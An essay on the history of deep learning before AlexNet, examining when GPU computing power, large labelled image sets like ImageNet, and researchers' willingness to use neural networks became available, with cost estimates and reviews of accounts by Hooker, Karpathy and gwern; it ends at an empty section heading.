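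In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), Chellapilla, Puri and Simard rearranged each convolution into one large matrix multiplication, which made training 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on an ordinary processor. Training on a GPU was 3.1 to 4.1 times faster. A laboratory that read these papers in 2006 would have had little reason to buy graphics cards, because it could have had most of the benefit from better code on the computers it already owned.

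That changed with CUDA, which Nvidia first released in 2007. CUDA is a programming language similar to C, which most researchers already knew, and it let them write ordinary calculations for a GPU. *Neural network implementation using cuda and openmp* (Jang, Park and Jung, 2008) pointed out that before CUDA, researchers had to master the languages that graphics programmers use for shading. Ian Buck, one of the three who had struggled with the drawing programs in 2005, had by then moved to Nvidia and led the work on CUDA.

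The reported gains then rose from threefold or fourfold to between tenfold and a hundredfold. Raina and colleagues, at Stanford, used a GTX 280 graphics card with 1 gigabyte of memory for unsupervised pretraining, which was then popular. The card was up to 72 times faster than a dual-core processor running a well-tuned library, though only about 10 times faster for networks in which each unit took input from just a patch of the image. They could train a network with 100 million parameters in about a day instead of several weeks. The comparable networks they found in the literature had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters.

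Their timings also provide an independent check on the table above. The GTX 280 took 29 minutes to update 45 million parameters using a million examples. Their learning rule needs roughly ten operations per parameter for each example, so the card performed about 0.26 trillion FLOP per second. At that rate, it would have finished AlexNet's arithmetic in about three weeks. Convolutions are harder to run efficiently than the large matrices in this test, so the real time would have been longer, but one graduate student with one card could still have done it.

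In December 2009, Scherer and Behnke reported in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* that CUDA made training convolutional networks about a hundred times faster. They wrote that ordinary processors were too slow for large sets of high-resolution images, and that the speed-up made it possible to apply these networks to natural photographs, which is close to what AlexNet did nearly three years later.

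In 2010, Cireşan's group reported its 40-fold speed-up on digits, using plain networks on a GTX 280. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes the group's program for training convolutional networks of almost any layout "within days instead of months". Earlier GPU programs had fixed the layout to suit the card. Moving from a GTX 285 to a GTX 480 made the program two to three times faster, partly because the newer card had a general-purpose cache that spared the programmer a lot of manual tuning.

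In January 2011, the group's computer held two GTX 480s and two GTX 580s. Krizhevsky would later train AlexNet on two GTX 580s as well. The group used its cards on digits, photographs of toys and the 32-by-32-pixel pictures of CIFAR-10, and won several contests with smaller images that year.

### Hooker's hardware lottery and Karpathy's infrastructure

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker attributes the long delay to the chips. She uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost. A conventional processor works through its instructions more or less one at a time and fetches its data from memory through a narrow channel. This works well for running many different programs but poorly for multiplying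 large matrices, which is most of what training a neural network involves.

Hinton and others were already arguing in the 1980s that neural networks would need massively parallel machines, and several groups built special chips in the late 1980s and 1990s. Hooker argues that these chips failed for economic reasons. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, there was no consumer market to pay for it, and general-purpose processors were improving so fast that they soon overtook any special design. Steinkraus and colleagues, who had watched or taken part in several such projects, gave much the same explanation. Graphics cards avoided this problem because people who played video games paid for them, which Hooker calls a fluke.

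Software also held neural networks back. Until the mid-1990s, AI students mostly learned LISP and Prolog, which were designed for logic and made neural networks awkward to write. According to Hooker, good tools for neural networks appeared only around 2002.

Hooker's argument fits the years before 2007 well. It also explains why neural networks gained more from GPUs than their rivals did, which the price of chips alone does not. When Steinkraus and colleagues looked for methods to run on a graphics card, they ruled out SVMs and decision trees because these needed to access memory too often. But Hooker overstates the case when she writes that it simply wasn't possible to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors. LeCun had done it by 1989, and a desktop processor could have trained Cireşan's deep digit networks to a low error within days. Hardware also can't explain why so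 many researchers preferred SVMs, which needed far more arithmetic to recognize a digit. Once CUDA was out, ordinary shops sold the right chips, so the hardware lottery accounts for little of the delay after that.

Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network and drew a different lesson from it, that computing infrastructure and software had set the upper limit on progress in deep learning for decades. He gives most of the credit for AlexNet to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, built the web services behind ImageNet, and developed GPUs and CUDA. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did what he calls the final assembly. Asked what could have brought AlexNet ten years earlier, he could not name any one thing, only support for the large organisations that make such small improvements.

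Hooker and Karpathy agree that hardware held neural networks back. Hooker argues that they could have succeeded much sooner if someone had funded a different kind of chip, while Karpathy thinks too many parts were missing for one decision to matter.

Karpathy seems to be right about 2002. A desktop computer of that year was perhaps twice as fast as one from 2000, so a million dollars would have bought enough of them for one training run at a time. But it would not have bought dropout, software to make 800 computers train one network, or a million labelled photographs. His argument is much weaker for 2009. By then the graphics cards, the programming language and published examples of fast training all existed, and one determined student could have written most of the remaining code, as Krizhevsky did soon afterwards.

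### How long the computing power went unused

The growth of training runs suggests that researchers before 2012 could have spent more on computation than they did. OpenAI estimates that the computation used in notable results doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly the rate at which chips improved, so researchers were in effect spending a steady amount. From 2012 to 2018 the doubling time was 3.4 months, mainly because researchers used more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), using 121 systems, puts the change at around 2010 and the doubling times at about 21 months before and 6 months after. Chips did not suddenly become cheap enough in 2010 or 2012 to explain the faster growth. People could have put the money and hardware into larger networks earlier if they had expected such networks to work. Epoch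 AI has calculated that 2012's graphics cards could have supported a training run as large as GPT-4's for about $5 billion.

At least one company was already spending on this scale before the 2012 contest. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network at Google on 10 million unlabelled images, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores for three days. Even if each core performed only 1 billion FLOP per second, that was enough arithmetic to train AlexNet eight times, so a company with that many machines did not need graphics cards to train it.

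The earliest reasonable date for an ordinary laboratory is 2007, when CUDA made the GeForce 8800 GTX usable for this work. The nine cards needed for a full-sized AlexNet would have cost about $5,400, but the team would have had to split the network across them and write all the software from scratch. Without rectified units, the network would also have needed several times as much computation. By the end of 2009 those difficulties had mostly gone. Five cards costing about $3,000 were fast enough, Raina's group had trained a network with more parameters than AlexNet on a single card, and Scherer and Behnke had shown that convolutional networks ran well on such hardware. Computing power on the scale of AlexNet was therefore affordable but almost unused for three to five years before October 2012, and three years is the safer estimate.

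## When enough labelled images existed

AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million photographs with labels that people had checked. Before 2009, no free collection of full-size photographs with checked labels held more than a few tens of thousands. A team with enough graphics cards in 2007 would therefore have had nothing suitable to train on.

### Why a large network fails on a small collection

A network with 60 million parameters can fit a few thousand photographs in a huge number of ways, most of which depend on accidental details, such as a patch of sky in one picture or a watermark in another. Overfitting, which dropout had to reduce even on ImageNet, is therefore much worse on a small collection.

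Counting information gives a rough idea of the problem. A label from N equally common categories carries log₂ N bits. Caltech 101, a popular collection of the 2000s, has 101 categories, and researchers usually trained on 30 images of each:

3,030 × log₂ 101 ≈ 20,000 bits.

The contest's 1.2 million labels from 1,000 categories carry about 12 million bits. AlexNet has 3,000 parameters for each bit in the Caltech labels and five for each bit in the contest's labels. This ratio is only a guide, because networks often do better than it suggests. In 1998 LeCun's group was puzzled by how well networks with so many parameters recognized digits.

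In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a slightly modified AlexNet from random values on Caltech 101, and it classified 46.5% of new images correctly. Two leading methods with hand-designed features scored 81% and 84%. When they first trained the network on ImageNet and then trained only a new last layer on the Caltech images, it scored 86.5%. The network's design was the same both times, so the improvement came from the ImageNet photographs.

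The network also gained far more from extra images than competing methods. Going from 15 to 30 training images per category raised its score from 22.8% to 46.5%, while one of the hand-designed methods went from 73.2% to 84.3%.

*Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), a master's thesis, shows this overfitting. A network more than twice the size of AlexNet, trained from scratch on a small collection, scored 99.7 out of 100 on its training images but 39.8 on new ones, where the better of two hand-designed methods scored 61.6. Even ImageNet's contest images could be too few. Zeiler and Fergus widened the middle layers of a network, then enlarged its fully connected layers as well. The second change cut its error on the training images from 18.8% to 10.0% but raised its error on new images from 37.5% to 38.3%.

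### The collections before ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li built the Caltech 101 image collection as a doctoral student. According to Understanding AI, she found candidate images with Google's image search and checked them herself over a few months. The other collections of the time were of similar size or had serious drawbacks. Most of the figures below come from *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) and from Russakovsky and colleagues.

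| Collection | Year | Images | Categories | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 | 2004 | 9,144 | 101 | small |
| LabelMe | 2005 | 30,000 | about 200 | small |
| ESP game, public part | 2006 | 60,000 | players' own words | vague labels |
| Caltech 256 | 2007 | 30,607 | 256 | small |
| Lotus Hill | 2007 | 50,000 | about 200 | not free |
| Tiny Images | 2008 | 80 million | words from WordNet | unchecked, 32 by 32 pixels |
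| PASCAL VOC | 2010 | 19,737 | 20 | small |

Some of these projects, such as LabelMe and Lotus Hill, focused on detail and gave the outline of each object as well as its name. The ESP game came closer to ImageNet's scale. It showed one picture to two online players, who scored when they typed the same word. Unpaid players labelled millions of images this way, but only 60,000 became public. Players in a hurry also typed "bird" more often than "sparrow", and a picture labelled "bank" might show a river or a building.

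### How Li's group built ImageNet

Li became an assistant professor at Princeton in January 2007. According to Princeton Engineering's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind unlocked*, Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who had spent twenty years on WordNet, had the office next door. WordNet is a database that groups English words by meaning and places each group under a broader one, so German shepherd comes under dog, and dog under mammal. Li took her categories from WordNet's nouns and aimed for 500 to 1,000 photographs of each.

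A search engine returned at most about a thousand images per query, so Deng and colleagues searched for every synonym, added the broader word ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them over 10,000 candidate images per category, most of them wrong. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, reports that 26% of the candidates for mammals were good. The share ranged from 80% for bottlenose dolphins to 1% for the fanaloka, a small mammal from Madagascar.

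People had to pick out the good ones. Li first planned to hire undergraduates, and worked out how long the job would take if three people looked at every candidate, at two images a second:

40,000 categories × 10,000 candidates × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds, or 19 years.

That figure assumes one person looking day and night. At 2,000 working hours a year, the job would take more than 80 years. The group then tried letting software choose the images, but abandoned this too. Li and Deng (2017) explain in *Where have we been?* that a collection made by machine can be no better than the best algorithms of its time.

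In the summer of 2008 the group discovered Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks online for pay. ImageNet had no images in July 2008, 3 million in December and 11 million by April 2010. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part. Mechanical Turk let thousands of people work at once, though it didn't make each person faster at checking a picture. Accounts of the project often say that it cut the labelling from 18 years to two, but the finished collection also had about 22,000 categories rather than 40,000.

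Understanding AI writes that Li could afford three workers per image. This is presumably an average, because Deng and colleagues varied the number of votes with the difficulty of the category. They had at least ten people vote on a sample of images from each category and used the results to estimate how far to trust later votes. Two yes votes meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining candidate image until the estimated chance of a correct label was high enough. In an independent check, 99.7% of the labels were correct.

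Few colleagues thought the project worthwhile. In 2007 a mentor told Li she had "taken this idea way too far" and should grow with her field instead of leaping ahead of it. In a later conversation with Hinton, quoted in flyingpenguin's *"Audacity" of AI Researcher Immorality*, Li recalled a respected mentor warning that the project could cost her tenure. She also said that nobody in machine learning would join it and that it had no funding. The claim about funding needs some qualification, since the 2009 paper thanks Microsoft and Google for research grants to Li, and several other funders for grants to her collaborator Kai Li. Olga Russakovsky, who worked on ImageNet as a graduate student, told Princeton Engineering that prestige came from building models and that most people couldn't see why a dataset would be intellectually interesting.

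The main computer vision conference accepted the ImageNet paper in 2009, but only as a poster. The group presented it beside a printed summary to whoever stopped, instead of giving a talk.

### What the labels would have cost earlier

The cost of building a contest-sized set of labelled images depended on the tools available. In 2000, WordNet existed and the web had many photographs, but image search was crude and there was no crowd labour for hire. By 2006, the web was full of photographs, Google's image search was five years old, and Mechanical Turk was open. Amazon had announced Mechanical Turk on 2 November 2005, according to KubeDojo's *Data Becomes Infrastructure*.

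Suppose that in 2006 one candidate image in ten was good, the average that Deng and colleagues give for web searches. A set of 1.2 million images would then need 12 million candidates, and having three people check each one would mean 36 million checks. Li's rate of two images a second is close to the limit of human vision, so one a second is more realistic for a whole shift. At that rate the work would take 10,000 hours. Students at $10 an hour would cost $100,000, and Mechanical Turk workers at an assumed $2 an hour would cost $20,000 before Amazon's commission.

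Kris Yotam's wiki gives a total of over 160 million candidates for the real project, which under the same assumptions would mean about 133,000 hours and $270,000. That cost is believable, since it would strain a new professor's budget and Li writes in her memoir that the lab spent two years near the limit of its finances.

Suppose that in 2000 people had to search for each photograph and needed two minutes to find and save a good one. Collecting the photographs would take 40,000 hours. Having two more people check each one would add about 700 hours. At $8 an hour, all this work would cost about $330,000.

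| Year and labour | Hours | Hourly pay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, students searching by hand | 40,700 | $8 | $330,000 |
| 2006, students checking search results | 10,000 | $10 | $100,000 |
| 2006, Mechanical Turk | 10,000 | $2 | $20,000 |

The speeds and wages are guesses, and any of these costs could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Even with errors that large, the labels would have cost much less in 2000 than the $1.5 million or more needed for desktop computers to train the network. By 2006 chips were so much cheaper that the labels would have cost at least several times as much as the $5,400 for nine graphics cards.

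### Digits and cheques, where labels came earlier

If a shortage of labels was holding neural networks back, they should have succeeded earlier wherever labels were plentiful. Handwriting is the best test of this, because banks and post offices had huge numbers of written characters and a clerk could label one in a moment.

To build a cheque reader in the 1990s, LeCun's group first trained a convolutional network on 500,000 images of letters, digits and other characters, along with distorted copies of them. They tested the whole system on 646 business cheques with printed amounts. It read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and left 17% for a person to read. Their previous system had also got 1% wrong, but read only 68% correctly. The group gave three main reasons for the improvement, and the first was a bigger network trained on more data. In an independent test in 1995, the system did better than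 other commercial cheque readers, and from June 1996 banks used it to read millions of cheques a day.

The public digit benchmark had no clear winner. LeNet-5 made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM, but after refinements to both methods, a combination of three smaller convolutional networks misread 0.7% of the test digits and the best SVM misread 0.8%. LeCun's group put the uncertainty in these figures at about 0.1 points, roughly the difference between them.

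The digit results show that larger networks could make use of more data. An early network with 2,600 parameters, sized for a smaller collection of postal digits, misread 1.7% of the benchmark's test digits. A network with 17,000 parameters misread 1.1%, and LeNet-5, with 60,000, did better still. Researchers in speech recognition, which also had large labelled collections, adopted neural networks before those in image recognition did.

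So neural networks did succeed earlier where labels were plentiful, though at first they matched SVMs on accuracy more often than they beat them. We can't tell from this history whether the labels or the easier task explains that success, because digits are also much simpler than photographs and the computers of the 1990s could handle them. The Caltech experiment is better evidence of the effect of data, since Zeiler and Fergus changed the training images and kept the network the same.

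### A missing input that money could have bought

On a strict reading of the existence test, the data was missing until 2009, when Li's group released 3.2 million images. On a loose reading, it was available from 2006, because an ordinary research grant could have covered the $20,000 to $100,000 needed to buy a contest-sized set. At the pace of Li's group in late 2008, the labelling would have taken about two months. The data was therefore an idle gain, but only for the two or three years between the opening of Mechanical Turk and the summer of 2008. It could hardly be called idle in 2000, when a buyer would have paid $330,000 for photographs and then needed over a million dollars' worth of computers to learn from them.

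Others besides Li's group thought such data worth collecting, and the ESP game and Tiny Images also worked at a scale of millions. But most researchers had methods that gained little from more images and became very slow with them. When Li's group tried established methods on 9 million ImageNet photographs in 10,000 categories, the best named the right category 6.4% of the time, and training it took the equivalent of six years on one processor. A researcher who tried a large neural network on a small collection such as Caltech 101 would have seen it fail badly, and one who used SVMs instead had little reason to pay for a million labels.

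Every entrant in the 2010 and 2011 contests had more than 1.2 million training images, and SVM-based programs won both years, so a shortage of labelled images can't explain the last two years of the delay.

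## Why researchers left neural networks and whether they could have known better

Most vision researchers had given up on neural networks years before ImageNet appeared, for reasons that were fairly good at the time. Few checked whether those reasons still held once labelled photographs and fast graphics cards were easy to get.

### How deep the neglect was

The most direct evidence comes from *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 paper by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt of Microsoft. They wrote that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour over the previous five years. They also recalled what the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading machine learning conference, had said in 2000 about submissions. According to the organisers, papers with "neural networks"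 in the title were less likely than others to be accepted, while papers with SVMs or certain Bayesian methods in the title were more likely to be.

Simard and colleagues give no figure for the correlation, and it doesn't prove that reviewers were prejudiced. The strongest researchers may already have moved to newer methods, so that the remaining papers on neural networks were weaker. Either way, a student choosing a subject would have concluded that neural networks were a poor choice.

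In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) searched 90,000 papers from fourteen leading research venues, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords belonging to five kinds of method. They then estimated how fast new papers on each appeared. SVMs rose quickly in the mid-1990s, a family of Bayesian methods rose in the 2000s, and neural networks lost ground to both. In 2013 papers on deep learning multiplied, while output on the other methods stayed level. The count may overstate the dip, because authors who knew about the NIPS remark had good reason to call a neural network something else.

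Computer vision researchers were still rejecting neural networks at about the time of AlexNet. In the prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators. They say the objection was that the paper used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This account concerns a single paper and comes from researchers whose approach later succeeded. But the objection would have applied however accurate the program was.

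Money was scarce too. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) accepted a proposal from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others for a programme on how brains and machines learn to see. Hinton led the programme for ten years, during which CIFAR gave it about $10 million. Split evenly among the fifteen or so people who pitched the idea, that is roughly $67,000 a year each, about enough for one graduate student. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, lists LeCun, Andrew Ng and Ruslan Salakhutdinov among the early members and reports that 28 people attended the programme's first summer school in 2005.

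Some researchers never stopped working on neural networks. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2013) lists convolutional networks for finding faces and people from 1993, 1994, 2005 and 2007, and one for labelling the parts of a scene from 2008. Simard's group at Microsoft, Ng's at Stanford and Schmidhuber's in Switzerland all trained neural networks in the 2000s. Koch and Peterson call neural networks a constant competitor to the other methods. The field had shrunk and lost its standing, but people could still work and publish in it.

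Retellings tend to exaggerate how far neural networks fell out of favor. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) quotes a newspaper profile of LeCun that describes neural networks in the 1980s as practically a dead field and taboo among scientists. Readers objected in the comments, and one pointed out that Bell Labs had been willing to hire LeCun to work on them.

### Why an SVM was a sensible choice in 2000

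A famous dispute over Minsky and Papert's proofs contributed to the first decline of neural networks. Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, notes that there was no such dispute behind the second decline and says its cause is still unclear. Koch and Peterson suggest that the main methods were about equally accurate on the data and computers of the 1990s and 2000s, so researchers chose between them on other grounds. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, told the two that this left machine learning open to fashions.

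SVMs had a strong claim on those other grounds, because a mathematical theory came with them. Its main author, Vladimir Vapnik, moved in 1990 to Bell Labs, where LeCun was already building convolutional networks. Vapnik's theory starts from the problem of overfitting. A program flexible enough to fit any labels at all will fit random ones, so a perfect score on its training examples is no evidence that it has learned anything. The theory measures this flexibility by a number h, the largest number of examples that a type of program can label in every possible way by adjusting its parameters. For telling two classes apart, a standard form of the guarantee holds with 95% probability:

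error on new examples ≤ training error + √[ (h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln 80) / n ]

where n is the number of training examples.

With 60,000 training digits of 784 pixels each, a weighted sum of the pixels has an h of 785 and the second term is 0.28, so its error on new digits should be at most 28 percentage points above its training error. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, its h is at least that large, and the second term comes to 1.30. A limit of 130 percentage points above the training error rules nothing out, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

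An SVM can avoid this problem. If every example lies within a distance R of the centre and at least a distance m from the boundary, then h is at most about (R/m)², however many measurements describe each example. If R is ten times m, h is at most about 100 and the second term falls to 0.12. Researchers could describe each image with a great many measurements and still have a guarantee, provided the SVM found a wide gap between the classes.

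But a network can work well even when the theory guarantees nothing about it. LeNet-5 misread less than 1% of new digits, and banks were already relying on a similar network. The theory could explain why an SVM worked but not why a large neural network did. Many researchers preferred SVMs for this reason, which is reasonable for people who want to understand their methods. But the lack of an explanation was poor evidence about which method would be more accurate on a harder problem.

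Neural networks were also unpleasant to work with. Training an SVM has one best solution, so two laboratories with the same data and settings will get the same result. Training a neural network starts from random values and can end in many different solutions, and Koch and Peterson describe the fiddling and repeated attempts needed to get an acceptable one. Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, tried neural networks as a graduate student at Berkeley in the early 1980s after hearing Hinton speak. In an interview that Liu quotes, Norvig recalls that the students' program learned two small exercises, but on its first real problem it ran overnight and then for another day without settling on an answer. The students gave up and went back to writing rules by hand.

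Norvig now thinks that the computers were too slow. At the time the students could hardly have told whether poor results came from a slow computer, a bad setting, a programming mistake or a method that didn't work. Mistakes are especially hard to find in a neural network because learning compensates for them. Around 1962 Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford demonstrated a network built from electronic parts, and only later discovered that about a quarter of its circuitry was defective. Karpathy, whom Liu also quotes, warns that a network with a mistake in it will usually train but "silently work a bit worse". A researcher whose network did worse than an SVM might therefore have had the better method but a hidden error.

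Simard and colleagues tried to remove these obstacles. To check a program, they changed each input and parameter slightly, measured how the output moved, and compared that with the change backpropagation had calculated. They also left out most of the special techniques recommended in earlier papers, after finding that these didn't help. They wrote that research had slowed because people believed training a network took "arcane black magic", and that some of the magic was probably left over from when computers were slower.

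They tested their simplified networks on LeCun's digits and made extra training images in two ways. Simple distortions shift, rotate or slant the whole digit. Elastic distortions move each pixel by a random amount, smoothed so that neighbouring pixels move together, which imitates the small wobbles of a writer's hand.

| Method | Extra training images | Test digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| Best SVM published by then | simple distortions | 0.6% |
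| LeNet-5, from 1998 | simple distortions | 0.8% |
| Plain network, 800 hidden units | none | 1.6% |
| Plain network, 800 hidden units | simple distortions | 1.1% |
| Plain network, 800 hidden units | elastic distortions | 0.7% |
| Simplified convolutional network | simple distortions | 0.6% |
| Simplified convolutional network | elastic distortions | 0.4% |

The network in the bottom row made 40 errors in 10,000, the best result anyone had reported on these digits. The best SVM made 60. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the table includes no SVM trained on elastic distortions, and the two methods tied when trained on simple distortions. Still, a researcher in 2003 who preferred SVMs for handwriting could no longer cite better accuracy as the reason.

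For photographs, results still supported the same preference. The standard approach, which LeCun dates from 2005, combined an SVM with hand-designed features. These mostly summarized which way the edges run in each small patch of a picture. On small collections of pictures, such features easily beat neural networks because their designers had supplied knowledge that a network would have had to learn.

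### Contests and the demand for insight

Researchers judged both methods by benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with shared data and a single score. Koch and Peterson, who interviewed 45 people for their history, trace the practice to DARPA, the US defence research agency. For decades DARPA had given large grants to a few AI laboratories with little checking. According to a history DARPA commissioned, its managers judged a project partly by how nervous the person presenting it looked. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed a contest in which the team with the highest accuracy on unseen data would win the grant and all the teams would have to share their methods.

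The first contest, in 1987, was in speech recognition. A team from Carnegie Mellon entered a program built on hand-written rules. BBN Technologies, a research company, entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds tend to follow which. The statistical program won narrowly that year and easily the next, against more competitors. The method had existed since the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering". Earlier computers had been too slow, and recordings too few, for it to work well.

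This reversal in a neighbouring field was the same kind that AlexNet brought about in vision 25 years later. A researcher in 1995 who knew the story had some reason to suspect that hand-designed vision systems might go the same way. It gave no particular reason to favour neural networks, though, since SVMs also learn from data, and many people in vision could feel they had already taken the lesson.

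Benchmarks spread from speech to text and then to images. Over time, beating the best existing score became close to a requirement for publishing at the main machine learning conferences. Koch and Peterson argue that this makes researchers cautious, because the surest way to get a better score is to slightly change the current best method. They are describing deep learning after 2012, but the incentive would have been the same when the best method for photographs was an SVM.

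A benchmark table also doesn't show how a method responds to more data. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, but Koch and Peterson report that tables of final scores have largely replaced these curves. On Caltech 101, a neural network would appear far behind a hand-designed method in a table, but a curve would show it gaining about twice as much from the same extra images. Zeiler and Fergus reported this difference only in 2013, but a group that had trained a convolutional network on the same pictures in 2006 could have drawn a similar curve.

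Benchmarks can't fully explain why researchers left neural networks, because in handwriting recognition they turned away from a method that was winning. In an interview with Norvig that Liu quotes, the interviewer remembers Daphne Koller, a prominent AI researcher, saying in about 2003 that the best handwriting systems were neural networks but were too ad hoc to focus on. Norvig had felt much the same. LeCun's digit reader had seemed over-engineered to him, with researchers discussing what to change for a single numbered image. Looking back, he thinks the system's success should have been taken as a sign that the approach was good.

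The reviewers who wanted insight from LeCun's paper were applying a similar standard, and they had some justification. A hand-designed vision system embodies an idea about how seeing works, which other people can criticise and reuse. A trained network of the time consisted of thousands or millions of numbers that nobody could interpret. If the aim of the field was to understand vision, neural networks were a poor choice even when they scored well. Krizhevsky and colleagues complain of a different mistake, which is that most vision researchers assumed a network shown only pictures and labels would never learn to name the objects in natural photographs. That was a prediction about performance, and the networks' failure to explain vision was no evidence for it.

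Vision researchers also discounted the results on digits, which they regarded as a toy problem. One leading sceptic told Hinton that only results on the photographs the field used would persuade people. The request was reasonable, but it was nearly impossible to meet before ImageNet because no collection of photographs was large enough.

### Gwern's account of a trap

Deep learning surprised almost everyone, including gwern, a writer who followed AI from outside the universities. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for a 2019 newsletter that survives as a repost, gwern argues that the nature of the method caused the delay and that better judgement would have shortened it very little.

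1. With little data and slow computers, researchers get the best results by building their own knowledge of the problem into the program.
2. Programs made this way gain the least from more data and faster computers. Nobody can see this yet, because nobody can run any method on a large scale.
3. General learning methods therefore look worst, and they attract few researchers and little money.
4. Making a general method work takes many separate discoveries, and people find them only by running many versions that fail. Supercomputers could have run those versions years earlier, but only a success would have justified the cost, and there could be no success without the failures.
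5. The poor record discredits anyone who predicts that faster computers will help, so falling prices change few minds. The wait ends when a trial costs so little that researchers with almost no funding can run enough of them. By then the hardware overhang is large, and the gain comes suddenly.

Gwern concludes that no realistic change to history would have brought deep learning to the 1970s. Inventing backpropagation or convolution earlier would have made little difference, because researchers had plenty of good ideas but could not tell which ones mattered. If they had known the right techniques from the start, they would have seen steady progress from the 1980s instead of a jump.

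The fourth step has the best support. Small trials could not have shown the value of rectified units, and on digits they did not show the value of size either. Simard's group tried convolutional networks with more than 5 filters in the first layer and with 100 instead of 50 in the second, and neither change improved the results. A careful experimenter working on digits in 2003 would have concluded that larger networks were not worth the time.

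Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI who also worked outside the universities, gives an example of the fifth step. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, a blog post from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years. Yudkowsky used "failing" to mean "not yet succeeding" and added that this fact alone supported no particular conclusion. The post's main complaint was that people still advertised such an old idea as revolutionary. Still, its tone was typical of informed outsiders. The thirty-year record was weaker evidence than it sounded because it was about small networks. For nearly all of that time, nobody could have trained a network even a thousandth the size of AlexNet on photographs.

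Gwern's argument fits handwriting recognition badly. Its third step requires the general method to look worst, but convolutional networks matched or beat their rivals on digits from the 1990s on. They were also the less general method. A convolutional network makes, in the words of the AlexNet paper, "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images", while an SVM that reads raw pixels makes none. The contest gwern describes between learning and hand-built knowledge took place on photographs, where people gave their SVMs features that had taken years to design. People working on digits left neural networks for reasons of taste, theory and convenience, which are not part of the trap.

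A second difficulty with the trap explanation is timing. Gwern says the trap ends when one graphics card is enough, but affordable cards were fast enough by the end of 2009, nearly three years before AlexNet. Researchers spent part of that time on the trial and error that gwern describes, which produced dropout and showed the value of rectified units. But such a search takes longer when fewer people are searching, so neglect did add to the delay. The trap explains the shortage of researchers in 2007 better than the continued shortage in 2011.

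### The graph nobody drew

Gwern is usually willing to trust trend lines, but can't think of a performance graph that would have given the right answer about neural networks. This is the best defence of the sceptics, since it is unfair to blame people for failing to extrapolate a trend that nobody had plotted.

Some of the points for such a line were already in print. In 1998 LeCun's group had reported gains from more training digits. In 2003 Simard and colleagues more than halved a plain network's errors just by adding artificial training images, and concluded that the size and quality of the training set matter more than anything else. They cited similar evidence from work on text. They also attributed part of their improvement over the 1998 results to computers about thirty times faster, which let them go through the data hundreds of times.

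In 2010 the best plain network from Cireşan's group had nearly twenty times as many parameters as Simard's and misread half as many digits. Both networks learned from elastically distorted images, but they also differed in other ways, including the number of layers and the length of training. The result also suggests why Simard and colleagues had found no benefit from size in their convolutional networks. Those networks were small and already made so few errors that a test on these digits could hardly reveal an improvement.

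The published results could not show whether neural networks would also improve with more data on photographs. By 2003 their error rate on digits, the one benchmark on which they did well, was 0.4%, which left almost no room to measure further improvement. A forecaster would have had to assume that a method that gained from data on an easy task would also gain from it on a much harder one. That assumption was right, and the speech contests of the late 1980s gave it some support, but nobody tested it on images before about 2010.

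A different kind of forecast ignored benchmarks and started from the speed of computers. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match a human brain. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million places, ten times a second, and a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second.

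The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that a computer would need to run 100 trillion instructions a second to match it. He extended the trend in computer prices and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s for partly similar reasons.

Gwern names Moravec among the few whose predictions held up, and both forecasts look good now, but it is less clear how much weight a researcher at the time should have given them. Moravec's calculation was about hardware and did not specify which programs would run on it. Legg also relied on recent discoveries in neuroscience, which later systems hardly used. Anyone who took the forecasts seriously in 1998 had a reason to favour methods that could use far more computation, and neural networks were an obvious candidate.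 But as gwern points out, an appeal to the computers of 2020 sounded more like wishful thinking than science, and anyone making it had no experiment to support it.

### What one more attempt would have cost

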